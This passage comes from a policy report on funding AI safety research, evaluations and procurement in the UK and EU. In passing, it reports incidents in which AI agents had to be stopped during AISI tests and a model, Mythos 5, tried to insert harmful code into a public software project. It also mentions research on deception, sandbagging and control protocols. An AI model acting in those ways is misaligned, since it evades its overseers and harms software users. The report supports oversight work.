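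Winter and Bullock also claim that if AI may transform society within years or decades, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. Taken literally, this is the blank cheque that Davis rejected, and a finance ministry could not use it to choose between two teams. Their argument is more convincing for small teams whose skills stay useful as the danger changes.

### Waiting for evidence

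When officials put a risk under review for lack of evidence, they avoid spending money on speculation. Governments can always imagine more dangers than they can fund work on, and early guesses about AI have often been wrong. Waiting can also help them spend the money better. After July, AISI knew that it needed monitoring during each test and tighter control of internet access, whereas a grant for "loss of control" in 2024 might have funded something quite different.

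The weakness of this approach is that evidence often appears only because somebody paid to look for it. AISI learned what it needed from a test that an existing team ran on unreleased configurations of the models. If Britain had waited for proof before founding the institute, it would have known only what the companies chose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose their incidents this summer, at no cost to British taxpayers, but a company under more commercial pressure might say less, and a government with no testers would struggle to check.

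Waiting also works only if the first clear warning does little harm. In AISI's case there was no known harm, and the government found money for the new unit three months later. If recruitment in Britain takes as long as LawAI found it does in the United States, the unit will have few staff before early 2027. That delay is acceptable after a near miss, but not after an incident that shuts down a water company.

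### Keeping outside experts on call

A government could instead keep a roster of specialists who have other jobs and come in for emergencies, an approach known as surge capacity. LawAI argues for this in the United States because hiring hundreds of permanent specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive, and the people with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government. A roster also lets officials call on different skills as threats change, which is useful when threats are poorly defined.

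The savings could be large. If each specialist costs £150,000 a year, the invented figure used earlier, employing 200 full-time would cost £30 million a year. If they instead trained with the government for 15 of about 220 working days, their time would cost roughly £2 million, plus vetting and organisation.

LawAI describes serious practical obstacles to bringing in outside experts during a crisis. Many experts in America are not citizens and cannot get the necessary clearances. Others have a conflict of interest because they own shares or options in AI companies, which are a lot to give up for a few weeks' work. Their employers may also need them most during the same crisis. LawAI therefore proposes a reserve corps to supplement permanent capacity. Like military reservists, its members would be vetted in advance, practise together and have job protection.

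A roster helps only after somebody realises there is an emergency. On the morning of 28 July AISI had to stop the agents with the staff it had, so it needed people who were already watching its systems and had the authority to switch them off. Outside AISI, the people who best understood the two models probably worked for Anthropic and OpenAI, and putting them in charge of investigating their own employers' products would have been awkward. Independent specialists were more useful afterwards. AISI planned to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident, and that review could wait weeks.

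## Ranking research areas by asking experts

A government that cannot put a value on a danger can still ask researchers which work deserves money. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked that question about 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Several of the team work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

Earlier overviews of the field described research directions without ranking them. One of these, the Singapore Consensus, has since been through several more rounds of comments from researchers, companies and governments. The updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), sets out points of broad agreement, but a ministry with money for three areas can't choose them on the basis of agreement alone.

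### Who answered and what they rated

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers. Most had written papers that served as examples of work in one of the areas, and the rest came from further literature searches and recommendations. Only 53 (about 10%) answered, between December 2024 and early March 2025. About half of those who answered were academics, and only one reported working mainly for a government.

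Each respondent chose from 20 broad categories and rated areas within them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), on two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

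The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score", with a maximum of 25. They dropped the 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question, which left 76.

One of the 76 research areas is supply chain integrity, which means checking that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software that go into an AI system. Seven people rated its importance, averaging 4.57, and six rated its tractability, averaging 3.00. Its score is therefore 4.57 × 3.00 = 13.71, which ranks it 41st.

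| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, persuasion and related behaviour | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
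| 5 | Cyber tests | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 8 | Security of systems with many agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 41 | Supply chain integrity | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| 44 | Access control for model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 74 | Why very large networks generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
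| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Experts ranked practical testing and monitoring high and the theory of deep learning low. The wording of the second question may have favored testing, because a new test is progress that is easy to measure.

### Important areas that $10 million cannot fix

Supply chain integrity and the security of many-agent systems have the same importance rating but are 33 places apart in the overall ranking. Access control, which limits who and what can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), ties for third on importance but ranks 44th overall.

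A low tractability rating can mean that $10 million is too little, or that no amount of money would help much. The score doesn't distinguish between the two. If, hypothetically, $100 million over five years raised the rating for supply chain integrity from 3.0 to 4.5, the area would score 20.57 and come second. But it would also cost ten times as much, so a ministry should compare it with funding ten other areas at $10 million each, and a ranking of single areas doesn't allow that comparison.

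O'Brien and colleagues noticed the problem and separately listed the areas with the largest gaps between importance and tractability. They advise governments to consider spending more on these areas, including supply chain security and access control, over two to five years, because other funders seldom commit so much money for so long.

The advice is reasonable, but the researchers inferred it themselves and never asked respondents what more money would achieve. It is most convincing for supply chains, where somebody has to verify components from many suppliers. It is less convincing for "eliciting latent knowledge" (getting a model to report what it knows), which also has a large gap, because researchers there may lack ideas more than money.

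In a later ranking, *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had 14 workshop participants score areas of AI security and seven other experts judge how hard each would be. They published separate lists of the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective areas, and only two areas made both. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data and model weights while a computer is processing them, came fourth for importance but missed the cost-effectiveness list. A collection of trusted tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important areas.

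With two lists, a minister can see that most of the cheap items are not the important ones. Gekker and colleagues also took into account how much work others were already doing in each area, as Davis advised the Pentagon to do. The expert study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers how severe each risk is but not whether anyone can reduce it, so a ministry could use it to choose which risks to prioritize but not which projects to fund.

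### What the multiplication assumes

In the 2025 survey, the importance question is about the benefit of completely solving an area's main problems, while the tractability question is only about whether $10 million would bring progress. This mismatch makes the formula that combines them less reliable, because partial progress is more useful in some areas than in others. A partly finished set of cyber tests is still useful, but a supply chain check that covers nine out of ten suppliers may be worth little because an attacker can use the tenth.

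The importance scale also measures how strongly people agree, not how much harm the research would prevent. Someone certain that research in an area would prevent an accident killing 200 people could tick "strongly agree", and so could someone thinking of a pandemic.

Starting the scale at 1 causes a smaller problem. If every rater strongly disagreed that an area mattered but thought it easy to advance, the area would score 1 × 5 = 5, more than the area that actually came last. If the answers were numbered from 0 to 4, it would score zero. The same change would move tamper-proof hardware, now 48th, above access control. Neither order is more correct, so differences of a few places in the middle of the table mean very little.

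### How much weight 53 answers can bear

The respondents gave 546 assessments, about five per area. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If a fourth person had answered "neutral", the area's average importance rating would have fallen to 4.5 and its score to 19.13, tying it for fourth place.

The ranking is better supported for research on detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured. Sixteen people rated that area, which came sixth, and they largely agreed. Twelve people rated AI designs whose safety can be proved, which came 45th, but they disagreed so widely that the average matches almost nobody's opinion. A ministry might do better to ask the two camps for their reasons than to fund that area at a middling level.

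The recruitment method also gave respondents an interest in the result. The researchers invited people because they had published in these areas, and told them that the answers would guide funders. All but one of the 53 gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a strong signal of opportunity, but people rating their own specialities would probably give high scores anyway. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how far respondents favoured their own work. At least some did not, since the three people who rated the mathematics of training had chosen that category as one they knew and still gave it an average of 2 for importance.

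The 2026 ranking has a more visible conflict of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and standards for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of influence, but readers can't tell how the list would have looked without those three authors.

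Respondents could rate only the research directions on a list that O'Brien and colleagues built from a 2024 review of the field and talks with about 15 experts. Respondents then suggested 16 directions that the list lacked. The researchers deliberately left out policy work, so a government can't use their ranking to choose between technical research and, say, a law giving testers access to models.

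Every area in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability received too few ratings to be ranked. Tests of how well AI systems can do AI research, a subject the AI Security Institute studies, also received too few. An official who reads only the final table could mistake these gaps for low scores.

### Ratings that have aged

O'Brien and colleagues warned that new problems had already appeared by publication, including some from models trained to reason at length before answering. The incidents of summer 2026 give better grounds for checking particular ratings.

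Supply chain integrity looks more urgent than its 41st place suggests, because Mythos 5 attempted a supply chain attack when it tried to get harmful code into a public software project. The episode is stronger evidence of the danger than of whether research could reduce it. Real-time threat detection and incident response also looks too low at 33rd, now that Britain is funding a unit for rogue agents.

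The high tractability rating for cyber tests is doubtful for a different reason. Respondents were probably right that more funding would produce better tests, but nobody asked them how long a new test would stay useful. Models solved Zero Energy sooner than AISI had expected, and a government also has to pay to replace the tests that models solve.

The fourth place for monitoring agents has held up well, since AISI's July incident exposed the lack of such monitoring in its own tests.

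### What AISI chose to study

AISI published its research agenda on 6 May 2025 (techUK, 2025), the same month as the survey. *Our Research Agenda* names three factors in choosing what to study: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI particularly worsens it, and whether a government-backed organisation is best placed to work on the solution. AISI gives no scores or weights, so outsiders can't check how it applied the factors. The survey lacked the third factor, which is useful because an area can be promising and still be a poor choice for a particular funder.

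| Survey rank | Area | Closest work in AISI's published agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting abilities | Predicting what new models can do before testing them |
| 2 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests | Misuse of scientific abilities, with the details withheld |
| 3 and 6 | Deception and hidden abilities | Tests for models that deliberately underperform |
| 4 | Monitoring agents | Ways to control AI systems that may not behave as intended |
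| 5 | Cyber tests | More than 80 automated tests, and plans for cyber ranges |
| 41 | Supply chain integrity | No programme of its own |

AISI's research therefore closely matches the survey's top-ranked areas. The gap on supply chains may be smaller than it looks, since AISI does not publish all its work and the National Cyber Security Centre works on related problems.

The survey can't have caused the match, because AISI was testing models for cyber and biological dangers before the survey opened. O'Brien and colleagues name it among the bodies already doing such work. The match also provides little independent confirmation, because the researchers who answered the survey and the staff who wrote the agenda belong to the same small field and read the same papers.

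### What AISI paid others to do

AISI opened its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, the day after the survey closed. The fund had £5 million for research on "pressing, open questions", according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, and gave priority to work that would not happen otherwise. AISI's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 each, so the fund could support 25 to 100 projects.

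UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists four priorities: misuse safeguards, control, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and societal resilience. The first three overlap with areas the survey covered, but the fourth is mostly outside its list of technical areas.

The whole fund was worth $6.5 million at $1.30 to the pound, which is less than respondents imagined spending on a single area. Grants of this size suit a small team with a clear question, but they could not pay for the long security programmes that O'Brien and colleagues wanted governments to consider.

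AISI's Alignment Project was larger, launching in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent on similar research the year before. More partners, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, later brought the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026.

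AISI's *How to apply* required proposals to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and the team to be able to deliver. Relevance and feasibility are close to the survey's criteria of importance and tractability, but the survey had no equivalent of the other three. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, so the government did not choose the portfolio alone.

The three projects that AISI describes in detail resemble areas that scored poorly in the survey.

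| Project | Nearest areas in the survey | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero's "Scientist AI", designed to be safe from the start | AI designs whose safety can be proved | 45 |
| Economists at Yale and MIT, on rules and incentives for AI systems | Designing rules and incentives for AI agents | 56 and 64 |
| Physicists at Stanford, on making training more predictable | How training algorithms behave | 75 and 76 |

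AISI chose these three projects to show the range of its portfolio, so the other 57 may look different, and matching a project to an area takes some judgement. But its grants seem to follow the survey much less closely than its own research does. The grants may still be good choices, because reviewers were judging individual proposals, and an excellent team in a low-ranked area may achieve more than a mediocre one in a high-ranked area.

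AISI's alignment team also chooses problems by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and looking for steps that nobody can yet support. It turns those gaps into questions for fields such as theoretical computer science. A piece of mathematics may look useless alone but supply a missing step in such an argument, and a survey that rates every area separately would undervalue it. But if the overall argument fails for another reason, AISI may have paid for work on several steps that is of no use.

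Staff can favour their own ideas as easily as survey respondents can. The team planned to begin with a safety case based on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, helped invent it. Debate came 32nd in the survey, where ten respondents rated it. Irving may well be right about its value, but outside reviewers would be better placed than his own team to decide how much funding it should get.

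When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it promised another round that summer. It has since written on *The Alignment Project*'s website that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who need five years of support can't plan around a fund whose next round is uncertain.

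## The European Commission's tender for AI safety evaluations

In July 2025 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, invited bids for six contracts worth €9.08 million in total. It specified the tests and services it wanted, whereas AISI let researchers propose the work for its grants. Specifying the work gives a government control over what it gets, but officials have to know at the start what they will need until the contracts end.

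The Commission wanted the tests to help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its AI Office can monitor whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the Act (Article 89) and evaluate their models (Article 92), and the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability (Article 93). The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Unlike AISI, which can only advise companies, the Commission may have to defend its decisions in court, so both judges and scientists need to find its tests convincing.

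### What the Commission ordered

The tender consists of six contracts, known as lots. Five each cover one kind of risk, and the sixth pays for software to test AI agents. Arustamian, a procurement consultant, lists the sums in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*.

| Lot | Subject | €m | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1.80 | 20% |
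| 2 | Cyber attacks | 2.00 | 22% |
| 3 | Loss of control | 1.80 | 20% |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | 1.20 | 13% |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | 1.20 | 13% |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | 1.08 | 12% |

The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, shares its name with the law. It sets similar tasks for the contractors on the first five lots, who must:

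- hold workshops with the AI Office to agree on how harm could happen, and on the thresholds at which a result should cause concern
- build new tests that only the Commission can see
- adapt existing public tests to the same framework
- write a standard procedure and a reporting template
- carry out complex studies on request, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and testing methods

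Only the sixth lot is mainly general capacity, since its software can run tests for any of the risks. In Davis's terms, the Commission put almost nine-tenths of the money into named risks and about an eighth into capacity it could use against an unexpected one. The briefings and studies on request make the other lots somewhat more adaptable than those shares suggest.

The Commission allotted as much money to loss of control as to weapons, although loss of control is much harder to define. The contract therefore covers the definition as well as the tests, and the contractor's first job is to help agree on scenarios and thresholds. This order is sensible, but the Commission had to set the price before anyone knew what the workshops would conclude, and a test of gradual loss of control could cost far more than a test for one dangerous skill.

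The sums are small. The contracts with published dates last about three years, and if the others do too, all six lots together come to roughly €3 million a year. AISI's planned budget is £60 million a year, or about €69 million at €1.15 to the pound, though that pays for a whole institute and the tender sum excludes the AI Office's own staff. The weapons lot comes to €600,000 a year, which would pay for three or four specialists to cover four types of weapon, at the invented cost of £150,000 each used earlier.

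### A list of risks from the law

The first four lots match the four risks that the EU's code of practice tells companies to assess. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The fifth lot covers wider harms to people's rights and to society, which the Act also addresses. The sixth responds to a change in the technology. On its AI Act help site, the European Commission cites this lot when it explains how it might deal with risks from AI agents, and says its thinking about them is preliminary.

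The Commission announced the lots before the code was finished, so the finished code can't have determined them. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described all six lots and reported that the code had missed its deadline of 2 May 2025. More likely, both the lots and the code grew out of the Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and gives its own examples of serious risks. Lawmakers had therefore named the dangers by 2024. Officials set budgets for the work in 2025, and contractors will carry it out until 2028.

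If the AI Office funds tests of risks that companies have a legal duty to assess, it can use those tests to check the companies' work. Officials might learn a lot from a good test of some other risk, but it could be difficult to use for enforcement.

The disadvantage is that a new danger can fall under several items on the list. The agent incidents of summer 2026 belong partly under cyber attacks, partly under loss of control and partly under the software for testing agents. Three contractors could each leave the problem to the other two, or all build versions of the same test. The AI Office would have to notice and resolve this, and the contractors' regular briefings should help.

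### The winners

The AI safety organisation FAR.AI reported in *From Discovery to Deployment*, its newsletter for the last quarter of 2025, that it had won the weapons contract. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names two partners, SecureBio, which studies biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risk. Three subcontractors cover threat modelling, weapons expertise and test engineering. The six organisations share €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 each.

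The sociotechnical contract went to a consortium led by the policy consultancy Technopolis Group, with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) gives January 2026 as the date of the first meeting and the end of 2028 as the completion date. These two lots make up a third of the tender's value. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on harmful manipulation, but its announcement does not name that lot's leader.

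Arustamian had complained that AI tenders usually went to the same consultancies, which knew the paperwork but not the subject. The two results only partly fit that complaint. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice, so it is the kind of experienced supplier he meant, although it brought in specialists. FAR.AI's group is mostly made up of the specialists he wanted to bid.

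He also told bidders he thought an organisation with fewer than 15 people would need a partner, and that every bidder needed at least one substantial past project. These are a practitioner's rules of thumb, and the Commission may have scored bids on different criteria. If he is right, a small team with an excellent new test could take part only by joining another organisation's bid.

Outsiders can't easily judge what the contractors have delivered, because the new tests are private to the Commission. Secrecy makes sense, since a company could train its model on a published test, but it leaves the public relying on the Commission's word that the tests exist and work. The Commission could publish the number of finished tests and the dates it first used them without revealing any questions.

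### Seven months before the powers began

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 |
| Commission opens the tender | July 2025 |
| Bids close | 25 August 2025 |
| FAR.AI reports winning the weapons lot | Last quarter of 2025 |
| Work on the sociotechnical lot begins | January 2026 |
| Commission can use its enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 |
| Sociotechnical contract ends | End of 2028 |

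The Commission had two years between the Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's powers, and nearly half of that time passed before it opened the tender. Choosing contractors and signing contracts took about six more months, although BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* shows that bids closed only weeks after the opening. The contractors then had about seven months to build anything before August.

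AISI needed five months for Zero Energy, so seven months is enough for a difficult test if an experienced team starts at once. These contractors had to begin with workshops, and they couldn't finish a test before agreeing on what it should measure. Using existing tests was faster, and SecureBio (2026) planned to supply its Virology Capabilities Test ready-made and build custom tests for the gaps. On 2 August the Commission was therefore more likely to have adapted tests than new private ones, and more likely to be ready to test for biological risks than for loss of control.

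The AI Office also has its own staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office employed more than 140 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds. That is enough to supervise six contracts and run some tests. But in July 2026, a month before the office's powers began, the European Commission (2026) was still advertising for technology specialists to help enforce the Act.

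The European Commission has since promised a further call to set up an EU evaluation capacity that will cover cyber security. It expects the capacity to be running in 2027, at least five months after the powers it is meant to support take effect. Cyber attacks already had the largest of the tender's six lots, so officials apparently concluded that €2 million of outside help would not be enough.

### Room to change the work

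The notice lets Commission officials respond to improvements in models by ordering studies that they did not describe in advance, and the regular briefings can help them decide when to do so. If a new model appeared to help with a type of weapon that the workshops had overlooked, the office could ask FAR.AI's group to investigate it.

This flexibility applies within each lot. The Commission bought six lots separately, so money left over from sociotechnical research does not automatically become available for cyber tests. The notice lists building tests as a task but has no separate item for replacing them. A contractor could meet the specification with a test that every new model passes by 2027, and the Commission would then have to use its on-request work for a replacement.

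FAR.AI said in its newsletter that it would help the office "over the next year", but its later announcement gave three years. The contract may include yearly renewals, which would let the Commission change course, or the newsletter may have described only the first phase. Staged contracts, which the next section covers, include such decision points by design.

### Which tests a government should build itself

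The Commission bought all this work from outside. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo linked to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue that whether it should have done so depends on the test. Besides in-house work, contracts and grants, they consider letting AI companies build the tests. The companies have the skills and the models, but also an interest in their models doing well.

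In the memo's version of contracting, a public institute and outside specialists build the test together. The Commission's tender is closest to this, because the AI Office takes part in the workshops. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that people often need to know how a test was made to interpret its results. Taking part therefore gives the office some control over the tests and may also keep it from misreading the results.

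Officials first rule out anyone who lacks the skills, security clearances, model access or money to build the test. They then ask which of the remaining candidates would produce a good test fastest and which are independent enough, given how bad the harm would be. If the best-placed builder has a conflict of interest, officials ask whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work.

The table applies the criteria to two tests. The first, an example from Thurnherr and colleagues, measures whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. The second, added here, measures how far a model can change people's opinions. Volunteers state their views on a subject, discuss it with either the model or a human, and then state their views again.

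| Criterion | Weapons test with classified knowledge | General persuasion test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Rare, and partly inside government | Common in universities |
| Secret information | Yes | No |
| Urgency | High if models may already have the ability | Higher before an election |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Companies prefer a reassuring result, and the harm could be vast | Companies prefer a reassuring result, but the harm is usually less extreme |
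| Access to the model | Extensive | Mostly what any customer has |
| Cost | High | Moderate, mainly for volunteers |
| Testing skills | Advanced methods for drawing out hidden abilities | Ordinary experimental methods |
| Ease of checking | Low, because few people may see the test | High, because another team can repeat it |

For the weapons test, the first step rules out almost everyone outside government, so Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public institutes should build it themselves, with help from government weapons experts. For a test of whether a model helps novices use unclassified biology, they would instead fund several outside groups, and perhaps require companies to build tests that officials can verify.

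Many groups could build the persuasion test, so the choice depends on the second step. A university team could start quickly and has no model to sell, and the government could pay a second team to repeat the experiment. Grants or contracts to at least two teams therefore look best. The memo focuses on companies' incentives, but ministers' incentives are another reason to keep this test out of government. Ministers want voters to hold certain opinions, so they should not be the only people deciding which kinds of persuasion count as harmful.

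By this reasoning, the Commission was right to contract out manipulation testing and much of its biological testing. The weapons lot leaves a gap if the most worrying questions require classified knowledge that contractors can't use. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier companies could build highly critical tests for others. The Commission could ask the British or American government for such tests, but it would then depend on a foreign government for evidence against mostly American companies. The Commission and the US government's CAISI already both use SecureBio to build biological tests, which saves effort but could lead both to miss the same risks.

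The memo's criteria can also conflict, and it does not weight them. An AI company may be able to build an urgent test fastest, but it also has the strongest reason to make the test easy. Several of the memo's contributors work for organisations that build evaluations, including SecureBio, so their enthusiasm for funding outside groups deserves some caution. Their conclusion about classified tests is more convincing because it goes against their employers' interest.

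### Simulated funders

A simulation might be a cheap way to compare these approaches before spending public money. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) presents one with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, 51 groups of customers and four kinds of funder, including government. Over 40 simulated months, companies divide their budgets, the evaluator publishes scores, and everyone else reacts. Either language models or fixed rules can make the organisations' decisions.

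The researchers varied whether the evaluator published a test's questions and scoring weights or kept them private, and measured the gap between a model's score and how well it served the customers whose needs most resembled the test. Keeping tests private narrowed the gap for most tests but widened it for a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights rewarded. The researchers did not isolate the effect of government funders, but the results bear on the Commission's decision to keep its new tests private, because secrecy makes a test harder to game but can't correct one that measures the wrong thing.

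Rerunning the simulation without the government would not help a finance ministry decide how to fund AI evaluation either. The simulated funders give money to AI companies rather than to the people who test them, so the results would be about subsidies for developers. A useful version would let a government pay for evaluators and compare grants, contracts and in-house teams while holding everything else fixed.

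Even then, language models playing officials would show only how a policy could go wrong under the simulation's chosen rules. Dave and colleagues call their simulation a source of hypotheses and cite evidence that such agents vary less than real people. A simulated ministry might always respond sensibly to a bad test result, while a real one might delay its response until after an election. The simulation could still expose a possible problem, such as companies learning to satisfy a contractor's private test, and officials could then check the real contracts for it.

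## Buying in stages: iterative procurement

The European Commission fixed the price of each of its six lots before any contractor started work. A government can instead use iterative procurement, which means buying in short stages and keeping the right to stop, change or enlarge the purchase after each one. Officials then see some results before they commit most of the money.

### How a staged purchase works

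Officials describe the problem and publish the criteria for judging the results. They then give several suppliers a small contract each, perhaps to spend three months building a rough version of a test, and reviewers assess the results against the criteria. Officials can then end the purchase, change their requirements, or give larger contracts to the best suppliers.

Officials need to settle the criteria for judging a test before the first stage, or an impressive demonstration may persuade them to buy one that measures the wrong thing. If the test is meant to show whether an AI model could help somebody break into a water company's network, the criteria might be that stronger models score higher than weaker ones, security specialists find the task realistic, and a second team gets the same results.

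### Twelve small contracts or one large one

In a hypothetical example, a government has £12 million to spend on a new kind of test. It could give the whole sum to one supplier, whose approach has a 25% chance of producing something useful. Or it could pay twelve suppliers £250,000 each for a first stage (£3 million), then give the best three another £3 million each (£9 million).

If each of the twelve approaches independently has a 25% chance of being sound, the chance that all twelve are unsound is 0.75 to the twelfth power, or about 3%. The chance that at least one is sound is about 97%.

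The chance of getting a useful test also depends on whether reviewers pick a sound approach and whether £3 million is enough to finish it. The single supplier would have had four times as much. The table gives the chance of at least one useful test under different assumptions.

| | £3m is always enough | £3m is enough half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers always recognise a sound approach | 97% | 77% |
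| Reviewers pick three at random | 58% | 33% |

Even the worst of these results is above 25%, because three independent attempts are better than one. But the twelve suppliers may share a mistaken view of the threat. For example, they might all test whether a model can write malicious code, when the real danger is a model that tricks employees into giving away passwords.

Suppose the suppliers' shared view of the threat has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each approach has a 50% chance of working, and if it is wrong, none works. A single supplier still has a 25% chance of success, but twelve suppliers together now have at most a 50% chance, and adding more would not raise that limit. Officials can reduce this problem by choosing suppliers who disagree about the threat, even if some look less promising individually.

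### The legal tools

American agencies can buy a large computer system in successive parts, which is called modular contracting. In the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996, Congress told agencies to do this for major systems wherever practicable. Each part must be compatible with the others, and agencies should aim to sign a contract within 180 days of inviting bids and receive the product within 18 months. Modular contracting would suit a secure computing platform for running tests. It is less useful for finding out whether a kind of test is worth having, because it divides up something the agency already knows it wants.

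Some agencies can also sign "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the usual federal purchasing rules. The Defense Department can use them for research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, production of a prototype that worked, so one arrangement can cover several stages. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). These agreements can attract companies that avoid government work because of its accounting rules or demands for intellectual property. But GAO warns that they risk less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

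In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, created the competitive flexible procedure, which lets a public body design its own competition. The competition can include several rounds, demonstrations and negotiations, and the body can drop bidders after each round. It has to describe the process in advance and keep it in proportion to the purchase. This flexibility mostly applies before officials sign the main contract. The Act limits changes after that, so a department that may want to enlarge a purchase should write the option into the original contract.

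Grants fall outside these purchasing rules, which gives a funder more freedom to set its own stages.

### AISI's bounties for new tests

In late 2024 the AI Security Institute offered outsiders bounties, paid on completion, for building tests of AI systems that act on their own, including tests for dangers such as a model copying itself across the internet. It also wanted to buy or license better scaffolding so that it would not underestimate what models could do.

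Applicants first submitted a design. AISI extended the deadline from 30 November to 14 December because more people were interested than it had expected. It planned to choose designs by 19 January 2025 and give each successful applicant £2,000 for computing. Successful applicants then had until 15 March to deliver their tests. Those whose tests met AISI's criteria could expect £3,000 to £15,000, based on £100 to £200 per hour of development, and more for exceptional work.

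The scheme cost little to run. If AISI had let 50 designs through, paid £2,000 for computing on each, and then paid £15,000 each for ten of them, it would have spent £250,000, the same as one first-stage contract in the invented example. Part of the saving came from the applicants, because someone whose test failed might have received nothing for weeks of work beyond the computing money. AISI said it would try to tell applicants early how likely they were to win the £15,000.

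AISI also gave builders template code and a technical standard. Scaffolding had to run on Inspect, AISI's own testing software. Common standards make it practical to buy small pieces of work from many people, since an institute would otherwise spend much of its time making incompatible pieces work together.

A bounty suits small tests, but £15,000 would not pay for a cyber range like Zero Energy. AISI published these terms before anyone had delivered a test, so they are evidence of how cheaply a government can buy in stages, but not of how good the tests were.

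### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British funder of speculative research, used stages on a much larger scale in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that runs from 2024 to the end of 2027. The programme funds research on making AI safe rather than tests of existing models, but ARIA also had to commit money without knowing how fast models would improve. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use a mathematical model of something like a power grid to check that another AI system's decisions were safe.

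ARIA divided the programme into tooling, machine learning and applications. The planned sums below come from ARIA (2024), ARIA's later calls and Innovate UK Business Connect's guide for applicants, *ARIA*.

| Part | First stage | Planned next step |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: first call | £3.5m | Further calls |
| Tooling: software and ways for people to use it | £14.2m for 3 to 6 teams | Decision after 12 months on whether to continue |
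| Tooling: social and legal questions | £3.4m for 2 to 6 teams | A second phase |
| Machine learning | £1m for up to 5 teams | £18m for one organisation |
| Applications | £5.4m for about 10 teams | £8.4m about a year later |

The machine learning part was closest to the invented example. The call for its first stage, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered to fund one or two full-time staff in each team for three and a half months. ARIA chose two phases partly to reduce the risk of the £18 million award, and said it might fund nobody if no team was convincing enough. But the teams had to produce a detailed proposal instead of a working prototype, so reviewers would have learned how well a team could plan but little about whether its approach worked.

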